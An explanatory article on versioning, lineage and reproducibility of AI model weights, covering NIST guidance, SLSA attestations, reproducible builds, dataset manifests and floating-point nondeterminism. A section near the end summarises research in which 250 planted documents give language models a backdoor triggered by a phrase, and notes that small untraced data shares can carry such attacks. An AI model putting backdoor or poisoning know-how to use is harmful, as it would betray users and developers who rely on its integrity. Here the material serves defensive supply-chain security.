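# Versioning, Lineage and Reproducibility of Trained AI Model Weights

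## The problem of tracking trained weights

Software engineers use versioning, lineage and reproducibility to tell which exact program they have, what went into it, and whether someone else could build it again. These practices are routine for source code but work only partly for an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine its behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the difficulty in one paragraph of Special Publication (SP) 800-218A, its July 2024 guide to secure AI development.

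Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) write in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* that ordinary secure practices suit the source code that defines a model's architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect) and builds its binaries (the executable files a computer runs). They add that the weights, by contrast, take their final values only after training and fine-tuning, where "limitations in tracking all aspects of collection, processing, and training arise".

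The guide says developers should apply secure practices in full to the parts of a model that allow it, introduce them as far as they can at stages where security guarantees are hard to obtain, and document the parts and artifacts (the files and records produced in making a model) that the practices do not cover. That paragraph of the guide gives no format or example for this documentation. The guide as a whole sets out what to do but mostly leaves open how to do it; NIST was considering one-sentence implementation examples for a future version.

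### Standing of the guidance

SP 800-218A is a "Community Profile", which adds material for one kind of product to a general catalogue of practices. That catalogue is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), whose version 1.1 dates from February 2022. Booth and colleagues warn against using the profile without the SSDF. They call the profile a starting point for planning, not a checklist, and private organisations may adopt it voluntarily. It covers only cybersecurity and leaves privacy, intellectual property and bias to other guidance. Its scope runs from sourcing data through training and evaluation to building the model into other software. It excludes deployment and operation, so it does not cover what a hosting company does with the weights once a service is running.

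NIST wrote the profile because Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, instructed it to. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. NIST (2025) had described the profile as supporting the order, and NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* project page, as updated on 13 April 2026, omits that sentence but still lists the profile as finalized. The profile still relies on the revoked order for some definitions, including that of "dual-use foundation model", a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious risks to security or public safety.

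The underlying framework is also changing. Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 called for an update, and Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) published a draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, that December. NIST planned to issue the final text by 31 March 2026. Two weeks after that date, its project page still listed version 1.1 as final. This is only weak evidence that NIST missed its target, because the page also did not mention the December draft and so may have been out of date.

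A final version 1.2 with the draft's contents would change little for AI. The draft's change log lists a new practice on continuous improvement, another on reliable software updates, and several revised examples, none of which concerns AI models. The paragraph on weights would also stay the same, because the profile ties its AI recommendations to the tasks in version 1.1.

### Weights, pretraining, fine-tuning and checkpoints

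A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. A large model has billions of them. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes.

Before training, the weights are largely random. The training program then runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how wrong the outputs are, and works out for every weight which small change would reduce the error. In its simplest form the adjustment is

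w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

where w(t) stands for the weights after step t, g(t) for the gradient (the direction in which the error on that batch grows fastest) and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step starts from the result of the one before. The final weights therefore depend on the whole history of the run: the starting values, the data, the order in which the data arrived, and every setting along the way.

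Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In this stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning is any later training, including reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Developers save checkpoints during both stages. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment of training, often stored with the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights and commonly keeps running averages of past gradients. If a machine fails, the developer restarts from the latest checkpoint. A developer may also go back to an earlier checkpoint because the run went wrong, or release one from the middle of a run because it did better on tests. Anyone tracing how the released weights were produced needs to know about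 these choices too.

Trained weights are harder to track than the binary of an ordinary program because of the process that produces them. The NIST paragraph could be read as saying that weights are hard to track because they appear late, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since a binary does not exist until someone builds it either, and engineers track binaries well enough. Compiling a program typically takes minutes or hours, uses a list of inputs that a developer can write down, and can give the same result twice. Training a large model can take weeks or months on thousands of chips, draws on data from many sources, and may stop and restart under human direction. Booth and colleagues give a similar explanation in their introduction, calling AI development "much more of an art than an exact science" and describing developers working with code, data and parameters over many iterations.

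Trained weights are also hard to inspect. A reviewer can read through source code and may find a line that should not be there, but nobody can read through seventy billion numbers that way. The same paper notes that some models are too complex for easy, thorough inspection. Reviewers therefore have to rely much more on the record of how the weights were produced.

### Versioning, lineage, provenance and reproducibility

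People often use the four terms loosely because their meanings are close. An invented example helps to keep them apart. A hospital runs a model that summarises clinic letters. It bought the model from a supplier, which had fine-tuned an open model that a third company pretrained.

Versioning means giving each exact state of an artifact its own identifier. The hospital can use this identifier to tell which file it is running. A product name is unreliable for this because the supplier can change the file without changing the name.

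Lineage is the chain of earlier models, data and steps that produced a model. The hospital's model was made from the open model, so its lineage includes everything that went into pretraining, even data the supplier has never seen.

Provenance is the recorded evidence for such a history. NIST defines the word in two ways. The profile's glossary limits it to metadata about the origin or source of data. The 1.2 draft uses a wider definition from NIST's catalogue of security controls: "the chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" of a system, its components and associated data. The wider definition fits weights better, since much of what matters happens to them after pretraining. If the supplier states on its website that it started from the open model, that is a claim about lineage, whereas training logs and a signed record of the starting file would be provenance.

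Reproducibility is the ability to recreate trained weights from their recorded inputs. Versioning and lineage do not guarantee it, since a supplier may have complete records of a training run but no way to repeat it. Reproducibility also does not require full lineage. A student may be able to retrain a small model exactly from a folder of text without knowing where the text came from.

Reproducibility also comes in different strengths, and a claim that a model is "reproducible" means little until one knows which is meant.

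- **Deterministic** training gives the same weights each time on the same machine and software. This is enough for a developer who wants to replay a run and find out what went wrong.
- **Bitwise reproducible** training gives the same weights, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware as well. It is harder to achieve, partly because chips differ in how they order and round their arithmetic, but it lets an outsider with other equipment check the result.
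- **Behavioural reproduction** is retraining that matches a model's measured performance and not its exact weights.

Behavioural reproduction is by far the loosest of these. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly may have as few as 60 correct answers in common, and the test does not measure their behaviour on other questions. Behavioural reproduction can support a scientific claim that a training method works, but it is weak evidence about a particular file.

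### Three questions for an operator

The distinctions matter in practice because the hospital may have different questions about its model, and answering one well can leave the others unanswered.

Versioning uses two cryptographic tools to check whether a file has been altered. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. Two people who compute the same hash can be confident that they hold identical files, however large. A signature shows that a named party vouches for a given hash. The party creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

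The hospital computes the hash of the file on its servers and compares it with the one the supplier published. It also needs some assurance that the published hash is genuine, since an attacker who can replace a file on a download page may be able to replace the hash beside it. In the 1.2 draft, Booth and colleagues give examples of safeguards for software in general, which are posting hashes on a well-secured website, using an established certificate authority for signing, and storing integrity information apart from the release files or signing it.

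All this works as well for weights as for any other file, because a hash depends only on the bytes. But the check confirms just that the hospital has the file the supplier released. If someone had poisoned the supplier's training data by planting examples in it to corrupt the model, the file would still pass.

*Which models used a flawed dataset or training library?* Suppose researchers find planted text in a public dataset, or a fault in one release of a widely used training library. The hospital needs lineage and reliable provenance. The search starts from the flawed dataset or library release and moves forward to every model trained with it, directly or through an ancestor. The supplier's model may be affected even if the supplier never used the dataset, because the company that pretrained the open model did.

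Hashing the weights does not help here, because a weights file does not list what was used to make it. Someone had to record that at the time and pass the record on. In the 1.2 draft, Booth and colleagues suggest that software producers automatically review provenance and composition data for every component to find new vulnerabilities. The same search over models can only be as complete as the records behind it, and Booth and colleagues accept in the AI profile that the provenance of training data is not always known. If the records are incomplete, the hospital cannot assume its model is clean just because the dataset is not listed.

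A supplier may publish its code, name its data and sign the resulting weights, but this doesn't prove that the declared recipe produced them. The signature shows that the supplier vouches for the file, and the supplier could be mistaken or dishonest about how it was made. The most direct test is to run the recipe again and compare hashes, which requires training to be exactly reproducible.

How much the test can show depends on how closely training can be repeated. If training is bitwise reproducible, a matching hash from an independent laboratory confirms that the declared recipe produced the weights, and a mismatch means that something in the recipe is wrong or missing. If training is only deterministic, the checker needs the same kind of machine and the same software, and a mismatch on other equipment shows nothing. If only the model's behaviour can be reproduced, the checker must compare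 test scores instead of hashes. Similar scores make the recipe plausible, but they would not expose a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger, unless the tests happened to include that trigger.

The 1.2 draft suggests that buyers of ordinary software who cannot confirm a binary's integrity or provenance can verify the source code and build the binary themselves. To rebuild its model, the hospital would need the full training data for both the open model and the supplier's fine-tuning, a record of every restart and setting, and enough computing power to pretrain a large model from scratch. Rebuilding is a serious expense even for developers, who have most of these things. In the profile, Booth and colleagues advise developers to consider its time and cost when deciding how to respond to a vulnerability.

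## How source code and binaries are versioned and rebuilt

Users of ordinary software can often rebuild a program and compare hashes, whereas the hospital could not realistically rebuild its model. These users rely on a chain of records from the source code to the binary.

### From a commit to a matching binary

Most programmers keep their source code in Git, a version-control system. Each time a programmer saves a set of changes, Git creates a commit, a short record with its own identifier:

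commit ID = H(hash of all files, IDs of the preceding commits, author, date, message)

Here H is a hash function, so a change to any file changes the commit ID. Each ID also depends on the IDs before it, so altering an old commit changes the ID of every later one. A single commit ID therefore fixes both the code and its recorded history. The author field is plain text that anyone can fill in, so proving who wrote the code requires a signed commit.

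A commit rarely contains everything a program needs, because most programs use packages that other people wrote, called dependencies. A loose request such as "version 2 or later" can fetch different versions on different days. Developers prevent this by pinning their dependencies, which means committing a lock file that lists the exact version and hash of every package, including the packages that those packages need.

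A compiler turns source code and its dependencies into a binary. A build is usually called reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the output bit for bit (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*).

*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how intruders in 2020 planted malicious code in the update process of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, opening backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. Reviewers could have read the source code and found nothing wrong, because the malicious code entered during the build. An independent rebuild from the same source would have produced a different binary from the one SolarWinds shipped, so comparing the two could have exposed the tampering.

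Rebuilds can match because compiling takes little computation and has few inputs, and most of the remaining variation comes from incidental details, such as the time of the build, the folder it ran in, or the order in which the computer listed the files. Levsen's slide of common causes emphasizes timestamps, listing them six times before build paths. Developers can set a fixed date, replace the path and sort the files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that developers either stop the rest of the environment from affecting the output or record it so that others can recreate it.

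Recording the build environment does not guarantee that a rebuilt binary will match the original. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann studied ten years of Nix, a package system that describes build environments very precisely (summarised in Reproducible Builds, 2026). They could rebuild almost all the old packages, but in the early years far fewer matched the originals exactly. The share of exact matches reached 93% in 2024.

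### Debian's reproducibility rate

Debian is a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages. According to Levsen, on 9 May 2026 its rebuilding service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages in forky, the release then in preparation, and 95.6% of those in trixie, the preceding release. Both figures are for amd64, the usual processor type in PCs, and exclude packages that are the same for every processor type, which Levsen counts separately.

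These rebuilds depend on the .buildinfo file that Debian's machines write when they build a package. The file lists the source version, the processor architecture, the exact versions of the installed build dependencies, some environment settings and the hashes of the resulting binaries. The rebuilding service installs the listed dependency versions, builds the package again and compares the result with the one Debian distributes.

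A separate stress test varies the environment to find what could change or break a build. For forky on amd64, Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of packages as reproducible under this test, 3.3% as building with different results, and 0.9% as failing to build. Gevers (2026), a member of Debian's release team, acknowledges that some people call the .buildinfo method "easy", but argues that it addresses what users care about, which is whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they actually run.

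Debian's *bits from the release team* (May 2026) announced that Debian must ship reproducible packages. The release team's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if they fail the reproducibility check, along with existing packages that used to pass but no longer do. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that have never passed may stay for now.

### What a signed attestation proves

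Many users will never rebuild a binary themselves, so they need evidence from someone who observed the build. An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact that provides this evidence. The open framework in-toto, which is used to secure software supply chains, defines a common format in which the statement contains the artifact's identifying hash, the type of claim, and the claim itself.

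Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) specifies what a claim about a build's provenance should contain. Its provenance format has fields for the output's hash, the build platform, the kind of build, the parameters the user supplied and the dependencies the build fetched. Version 1.2 defines three build levels above Level 0, which has no requirements.

- **Level 1** requires provenance showing how someone built the package. It helps to catch mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong commit, but anyone can forge it easily.
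- **Level 2** requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the provenance. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the package since the build, though an attacker may still be able to interfere with the build itself.
- **Level 3** requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. Forging the provenance would then take a serious flaw in the platform. Users still have to trust the platform and its administrators.

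No SLSA level requires a build to be repeatable. A build can reach Level 3 even if its script downloads a file from a website and the file's contents change between builds. The platform should list that file among the dependencies, but SLSA requires only a best effort to make the list complete. Pinned dependencies, builds without outside inputs, and reproducible builds appear only among ideas for a possible Level 4. A level also applies only to one build, not to the builds of its dependencies.

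SLSA's maintainers accept independent rebuilding as one way to meet the requirements but do not demand it. Some builds are hard to make reproducible, and owners of closed source code may not want to share it with outside rebuilders.

Provenance and rebuilding also catch different faults. Muto and Suzaki, in work that Reproducible Builds summarises, point out that a rebuild can repeat a compromised build if both use the same bad tools. Bastin and Galowicz build software images on two separate platforms and compare the hashes. They argue that matching hashes protect better against tampering during the build than provenance alone does. Both points seem right, since the protection depends on how independent the second platform is.

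### The parts of a model that this chain covers

Developers can apply these practices to nearly all the ordinary software a model needs around its weights. This software includes the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a language model reads; GPU kernels, which are small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips; the inference engine, which runs the finished model for users; and container images, which bundle a program with the libraries and system files it needs.

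| Part | How a developer can identify it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | Git commit | It fixes the shape of the network but not the values of the weights |
| Configuration | Git commit or file hash | Settings typed at launch may leave no trace in the file |
| Tokenizer code | Git commit | The tokenizer's vocabulary usually comes from data and needs its own record |
| Training framework | Package version and hash | The package may not identify its source code |
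| Container image | Image hash | A label such as "latest" can point to a new image tomorrow |
| Compiled GPU kernels | Library hash, or source commit and compiler version | Vendors supply some only as binaries, and some frameworks compile others during the run |
| Inference engine | Git commit or image hash | A new version can change the outputs of unchanged weights |

Developers usually install training frameworks such as PyTorch as ready-made packages, often from the Python Package Index (PyPI). A hash identifies the exact package, but Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, explains that Python packages have no standard way to record the source code behind them. The usual binary format can list the build tools, but the source format has no place for such a list. Cannon proposes that build tools fill in these records automatically and that trusted organisations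 tell PyPI when they have reproduced a package.

### From a commit to a training job

Suppose the hospital's supplier wants to fine-tune the open model on clinic letters and keep a careful record.

1. An engineer commits the training script, the configuration and a lock file. The commit ID now fixes all three.
2. A build platform fetches the commit, installs the locked packages and produces a container image. It signs provenance that links the image's hash to the commit.
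3. A second platform builds the image again. If the developers have normalised the timestamps and other incidental details, the hashes match.
4. The engineer launches the training job. The launch record gives the image's hash, the command, the random seed, the number and type of chips, and the hashes of the letters and the starting weights.
5. The program loads the first batch of letters and begins to adjust the weights.

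From step 5 on, the chain no longer determines the result. The earlier records determine which program starts and what the supplier gives it, but not exactly how thousands of operations run in parallel on the chips, whether a machine fails, or whether an engineer intervenes during the run. Any of these can change the final weights.

The supplier can still hash the finished weights and sign an attestation that this job produced them. The attestation may be accurate, but an outsider can't confirm it by repeating the first four steps.

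Even a trustworthy attestation would take more work to produce for a training run than for an ordinary build. At Level 3, a platform may allow outside influence on a running build only if the provenance records it as a parameter. An engineer who lowers the learning rate during training is influencing the build from outside. The supplier would probably have to log every such change, or treat each restart as a new build that takes a checkpoint as an input.

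### Where training resembles compiling

Chaudhuri and colleagues define a build as a process that turns input artifacts and parameters into output artifacts. Training fits that definition, and the comparison is useful for record-keeping. A developer can hash the inputs and the output, sign a statement linking them, and later search for every model that used a faulty component. The main addition to software build records is that datasets also count as dependencies.

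Rebuilding is a less practical check for model weights than for binaries, partly because retraining costs so much. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) considers exact reproduction of AI training difficult but possible, but concludes that requiring it for a trillion-weight model would be unrealistic for most developers at 2026 prices. Hatta suggests starting with small, specialised models.

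The inputs to model training are also larger and harder to specify than those to a software build. Hatta lists the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn, the software tools and the hardware, and argues that no subset of these is enough to reconstruct a model. Some of the data may be impossible to share for legal reasons. SLSA's chain begins at "source", meaning material that people wrote or reviewed directly. A training dataset may contain billions of documents that nobody has reviewed as a collection, so treating it as source gives much less assurance than treating code as source.

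Finally, a failed match is much less informative for model weights than for binaries. When two software builds differ, Debian's developers can compare them with diffoscope and often trace the difference to something harmless, such as a date. Two training runs may differ in billions of numbers, and those differences don't reveal the cause. Developers also can't normalise them away, because the numbers are the product. Liu and Tsai ran into this problem even with quantized copies, which are smaller versions of finished models. Differences between build environments changed the stored weights.

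### Early attempts to attest training

OpenSSF, the industry foundation behind SLSA, notes that nothing on public model hubs shows whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. In October 2023, Google (2023) proposed that developers use SLSA and Sigstore, a set of open-source tools for signing software, to address such gaps.

The Sigstore project's *SLSA for Models* was a proof of concept on Google's cloud and on GitHub Actions, a hosted build service. *SLSA for Models in GitHub Actions* describes the GitHub version, in which a user chose a file format for the model and started a workflow. A Level 3 tool then generated provenance for the model, and anyone who downloaded the file could check that provenance.

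The provenance format could link the model file's hash to the workflow, the code commit and the chosen file format, but it did not yet include information specific to machine learning. ReversingLabs, a security company, quotes the team as writing that "our vision is to include specific ML information", which would help users spot a model that had been trained too little or on bad data.

The project's developers also expected provenance to show which models needed retraining after someone found a flaw in a training framework. Provenance can realistically identify these models without anyone repeating their training, but only if the provenance, or the lock file in the commit it identifies, gives the framework's exact version.

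## Recording the training data

Finding every model trained on a flawed dataset is harder than finding every model built with a flawed training framework, because models rarely train on text exactly as it was collected. Developers discard most of what they collect, split up the rest and repeat some parts, so the name of the original source is not enough to identify the training data.

### From web pages to tokens

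Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that published the data and code along with the weights. Most of the pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly releases copies of a large part of the public web. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) started with 104 of these copies, running up to the end of 2024, and extracted the text from the page code. They then used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, and text in languages other than English, which cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

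Deduplication removed most of those documents. Hashing each document's text identified exact copies, and removing them left 12.8 billion documents. A looser comparison found near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, and removing these left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut long passages that recurred across the collection, leaving about 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original number.

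The developers then sorted the web text into 480 groups by topic and quality. They trained many small models on different mixtures to find good proportions. They repeated the best text several times and dropped the worst. The final mix also includes scientific papers and code, and contains 3.87 billion documents, or 5.93 trillion tokens.

Practice varies between developers, but the table gives a rough picture of what each step leaves behind.

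| Step | What a developer can hash or version | What developers usually keep | What tends to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw crawl files, crawler settings, date of each fetch | The extracted text and the name of the source | The page as it looked at the time |
| Filtering | Code, blocklists, weights of any classifier | The code and a count of removals | The rejected documents and the reason for each rejection |
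| Deduplication | Tool version, thresholds, output files | One copy of each document | The addresses of the other copies |
| Mixing | Proportions, number of repeats, random seed | The target proportions | Which documents the program actually drew |
| Tokenizing | Tokenizer files, token files | The token files, at least during training | The link from a token back to its document |

Some of these losses can mislead an investigator. When Ettinger and colleagues found near-copies of a document, they kept only the most recent. If someone later discovers planted text at one web address, the copy in the dataset may be listed under a different address.

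The record should also list the tools used to process the data, with their versions. For the scientific papers, the team converted PDFs to text with several versions of one program and used a second program as a fallback. They also used two language models to help identify documents that contained personal information. Repeating the work with other versions of these tools could produce a different dataset from the same PDFs.

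### A dataset manifest

A dataset manifest lists a dataset's files with a hash for each. C2PA, an industry coalition, sets a standard for signed records of where media files came from, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to training data. One top-level signed record lists the address and hash of every file or partition. Training datasets are usually text or binary files that cannot contain such a record, so the developer stores it in a separate file.

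Suppose the hospital's supplier has 3,000 clinic letters in three files. It hashes each file, joins the three hashes in a fixed order and hashes the result to get a root hash:

root = H(h1 ‖ h2 ‖ h3)

The symbol ‖ means "joined end to end". A patient then asks the supplier to delete a letter stored in the second file. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters; a common type of real hash has 64.

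| Item | Letters before | Hash before | Letters after | Hash after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 1,000 | 7c1e | 1,000 | 7c1e |
| File 2 | 1,000 | b04a | 999 | 39d2 |
| File 3 | 1,000 | e85f | 1,000 | e85f |
| Root | 3,000 | 52aa | 2,999 | c917 |

The new root shows that the dataset has changed, and the file hashes show that the change is in the second file, but not which letter was removed. To identify the letter, the supplier would have to hash every letter separately and compute each file's hash from the hashes of its letters. If the supplier refilled the second file with a letter from the third, both files' hashes would change, even though only one letter had been removed from the dataset.

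The supplier should keep the old manifest because it describes the data the existing model was trained on. But once the letter is gone, nobody can rebuild the old version of the second file and check it against its hash.

Manifests also work at the scale of pretraining. In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) trained a set of research models on Olmo 3's pretraining mix. They pinned the dataset to one revision, published checksums for the input files and kept an index linking the training sequences to their source documents. As a test, they traced 170 sequences from eight points in training to their source documents. Tokenizing those documents again gave exactly the tokens the models had been trained on.

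Oba and colleagues did not train on quite the same text as Olmo 3. The web files mark certain repeated passages for removal but come without instructions for applying the marks, so they left the passages in. The marks affect 14.3% of the documents and 1.63% of the text. Two teams could therefore start from files with identical hashes and still train on different data. To prevent this, a developer needs a second manifest for the processed files, or at least the exact processing code.

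Dataset size is a poor substitute for a hash for identifying training data. Oba and colleagues counted 6.35 trillion tokens in a mix that the Olmo team reports as 5.93 trillion, partly because the two teams used different tokenizers.

### Why the record stays incomplete

Web pages change or vanish after a crawler has copied them. This does little harm if the developer keeps the copies, but a developer who keeps only the addresses may be unable to retrieve the same content later.

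Some datasets provide links to data instead of the data itself. LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022, lists links to more than five billion images with their captions, and each user downloads the images separately. A hash of the list identifies the links but not the images they return. Two developers who use the same list a year apart may train on different images, and someone who buys an expired domain can choose what its old links return. Hashing each image on download would at least record which images the developer received.

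Developers must also delete some data. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that it contained links to child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. Developers who trained on the original should not keep illegal images for the sake of a complete record, but they can keep the hash of the original list of links and note which files they destroyed, when and why.

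Copyright complaints can have the same effect. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin reviews the public summaries of training data that EU law requires. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes that developers rarely explain what they do when a public dataset they use becomes unavailable, as happened with Books3, a collection of books.

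Licensed data poses a different problem, since the developer may have a perfect record of the files but no right to share them. The developer could publish the files' hashes, which do not disclose the text, but these would help a publisher only if it held exactly the same files.

Text written by other models is even harder to trace. A developer can record which model wrote the text and from what prompts, but the text also depends on that model's training data, which the developer may know nothing about. Web crawls also contain unlabelled machine-written pages.

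### NIST's data tasks

NIST's AI profile addresses these gaps in practice PW.3, which has no counterpart in the general framework. Booth and colleagues ask developers to check data for poisoning, tampering, bias and homogeneity (too little variety) before using it, and to verify its integrity and, where known, its provenance.

A second task under PW.3 is to track known provenance and "document which data do not have known provenance". For example, the supplier might record that it bought 40,000 medical forum posts from a broker, does not know which sites they came from, and used them in one fine-tuning run. This entry gives an investigator a place to start, though it does not make the posts safer.

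Another task, PS.1.2, is to protect data from unauthorised access and changes. Booth and colleagues give it high priority and recommend continuous monitoring of the data's integrity. They ask developers only to consider storing the data securely for later reference "if feasible", but note elsewhere in the profile that reviewing it afterwards can help to find the root cause of a vulnerability. With only a manifest, the supplier could check for a file that others had already identified as harmful, but could not search the data for a suspicious phrase that nobody knew about during training.

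The profile also recommends versioning the tools that collect and process data, but it includes this in a low-priority task. That priority seems too low, given how easily an undocumented processing step changed the data in SwaFlow.

### How few documents can matter

Even a small untracked share of a large dataset may have a large effect on the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and on twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times.

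The researchers designed the documents to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

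Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor's success. In a separate experiment on an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

Behaviours more complex than producing gibberish may need more documents. The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that developers normally apply before release.

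Still, a developer cannot assume that an untraced share of the data is harmless because it is small. If a developer had traced 99.9% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, nearly four million would remain untraced, and 250 planted documents could easily be among them. The figure of 250 may not apply to Olmo 3, whose dataset is far larger than any in the experiment.

Even a better manifest, like a hash of the weights, cannot expose text that an attacker planted before the crawl. Signed records, which C2PA presents as a way to help prevent data poisoning, help only against changes made after the signing.

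A manifest also cannot prove that the developer used nothing else. The supplier could list its 3,000 letters accurately and train on another 10,000 that it left out. Evidence that nothing was left out has to come from the training run itself, such as logs of every file the program opened, and those logs are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the machines.

### Open and closed disclosure

OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, the day before it released the model in the EU. Current practices differ widely, as a comparison of this summary with the Olmo 3 release shows.

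| | Olmo 3 (pretraining) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Common Crawl | 104 copies, up to the end of 2024 | Named, but without saying which copies |
| Processing | Code, with document counts at most steps | General mention of filtering and deduplication |
| The text itself | Anyone can download it | Not available |

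If researchers found planted text in one copy of Common Crawl, they could search Olmo 3's training data for it, but they could not tell whether OpenAI had used that copy for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says only that its data from private third parties covers diverse domains. It names three earlier GPT models that wrote synthetic training data, but not the specialised internal and outside models that also wrote some. OpenAI's summary covers GPT-6 Astra and all later releases in the model's lifecycle, so readers cannot tell which data was used for which version.

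Even Olmo 3's record is imperfect. Ettinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that the developers assembled the published training mixes after training, as reconstructions of what the runs sampled. The mixes include all the tokens that the models trained on.

The rules partly explain OpenAI's brevity. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) aims to balance transparency against trade secrets. It asks for the size of the data only in three very broad bands, requires little about licensed data and does not require the exact mix of sources. It does ask for a summary of the web domains that supplied the most scraped content. The AIAL reviewers found in August 2026 that no developer had named specific sites, and OpenAI's September summary lists only types of sites, such as academic repositories and government resources.

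Other developers disclose more. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to lack one. AIAL gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A and an A+. A developer can publish a model's weights and still disclose little about its data. Microsoft's Phi-4, which anyone can download, gets a D and an F.

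Internal records can be good even when the public summary is thin, and OpenAI may well keep detailed manifests. A developer that cannot share its data could still publish the root hash of a private manifest on the day it releases the model. A regulator or auditor who later obtained the manifest could use the hash to confirm that the developer had not changed it since.

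## Why the same training recipe gives different weights

A developer can repeat a training run with the same code, data and random seed and still get different weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started training a language model with a billion weights three times, using identical starting weights, code and seed. After one training step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between runs, even between runs on the same machine.

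### One training step

In each training step, the program computes the loss (the model's error on a batch) in a forward pass, works back through the layers to find the gradient in a backward pass, and then updates the weights.

The seed determines the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. With the seed, code and data fixed, each training step mathematically has only one result. Computing that result consists mostly of addition. Each number in a matrix product is a sum of products, often thousands of them, and the gradient for a batch is an average over its examples. On a computer, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

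### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Around 100 million, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart. The computer cannot store 100,000,001, so it rounds it to 100,000,000. As a result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, rounding removes the 1 before the subtraction. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains.

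Adding a network's numbers in a different order usually changes only the last digits of the sum, because the numbers rarely differ extremely in size. But to save time and memory, developers often use 16-bit numbers in parts of training, which are rounded more coarsely than 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 gives 256.

### How parallel hardware changes the order

A GPU splits a long sum across many parallel lanes, then combines their partial sums. If it always combines them in the same pattern, the result is the same each time on that chip. Some routines instead use atomic additions, in which each lane adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The order of the additions depends on timing, so the total can differ between runs on the same machine. Chang and colleagues suspect a routine that adds in a varying order in the backward pass of attention (the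 part of the network that relates pieces of text to one another), but they did not isolate the cause.

Chips also differ in how they add numbers. Modern GPUs multiply matrices in dedicated units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. *Hawkeye* (2026) finds by experiment that the tensor cores in NVIDIA's Ampere generation add products in groups and cut off low digits when aligning them. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) compares the group sizes, precision and rounding of eleven GPUs. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) describes such differences between manufacturers and between generations of one manufacturer's GPUs, and notes that these details are undocumented. Because of these differences, a training record should name the GPU model.

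The same problem arises between GPUs. In a common arrangement, each GPU computes a gradient from its share of the batch, and the cluster adds the results. With four GPUs, the cluster might compute ((g₁ + g₂) + g₃) + g₄ or (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄), which can round differently.

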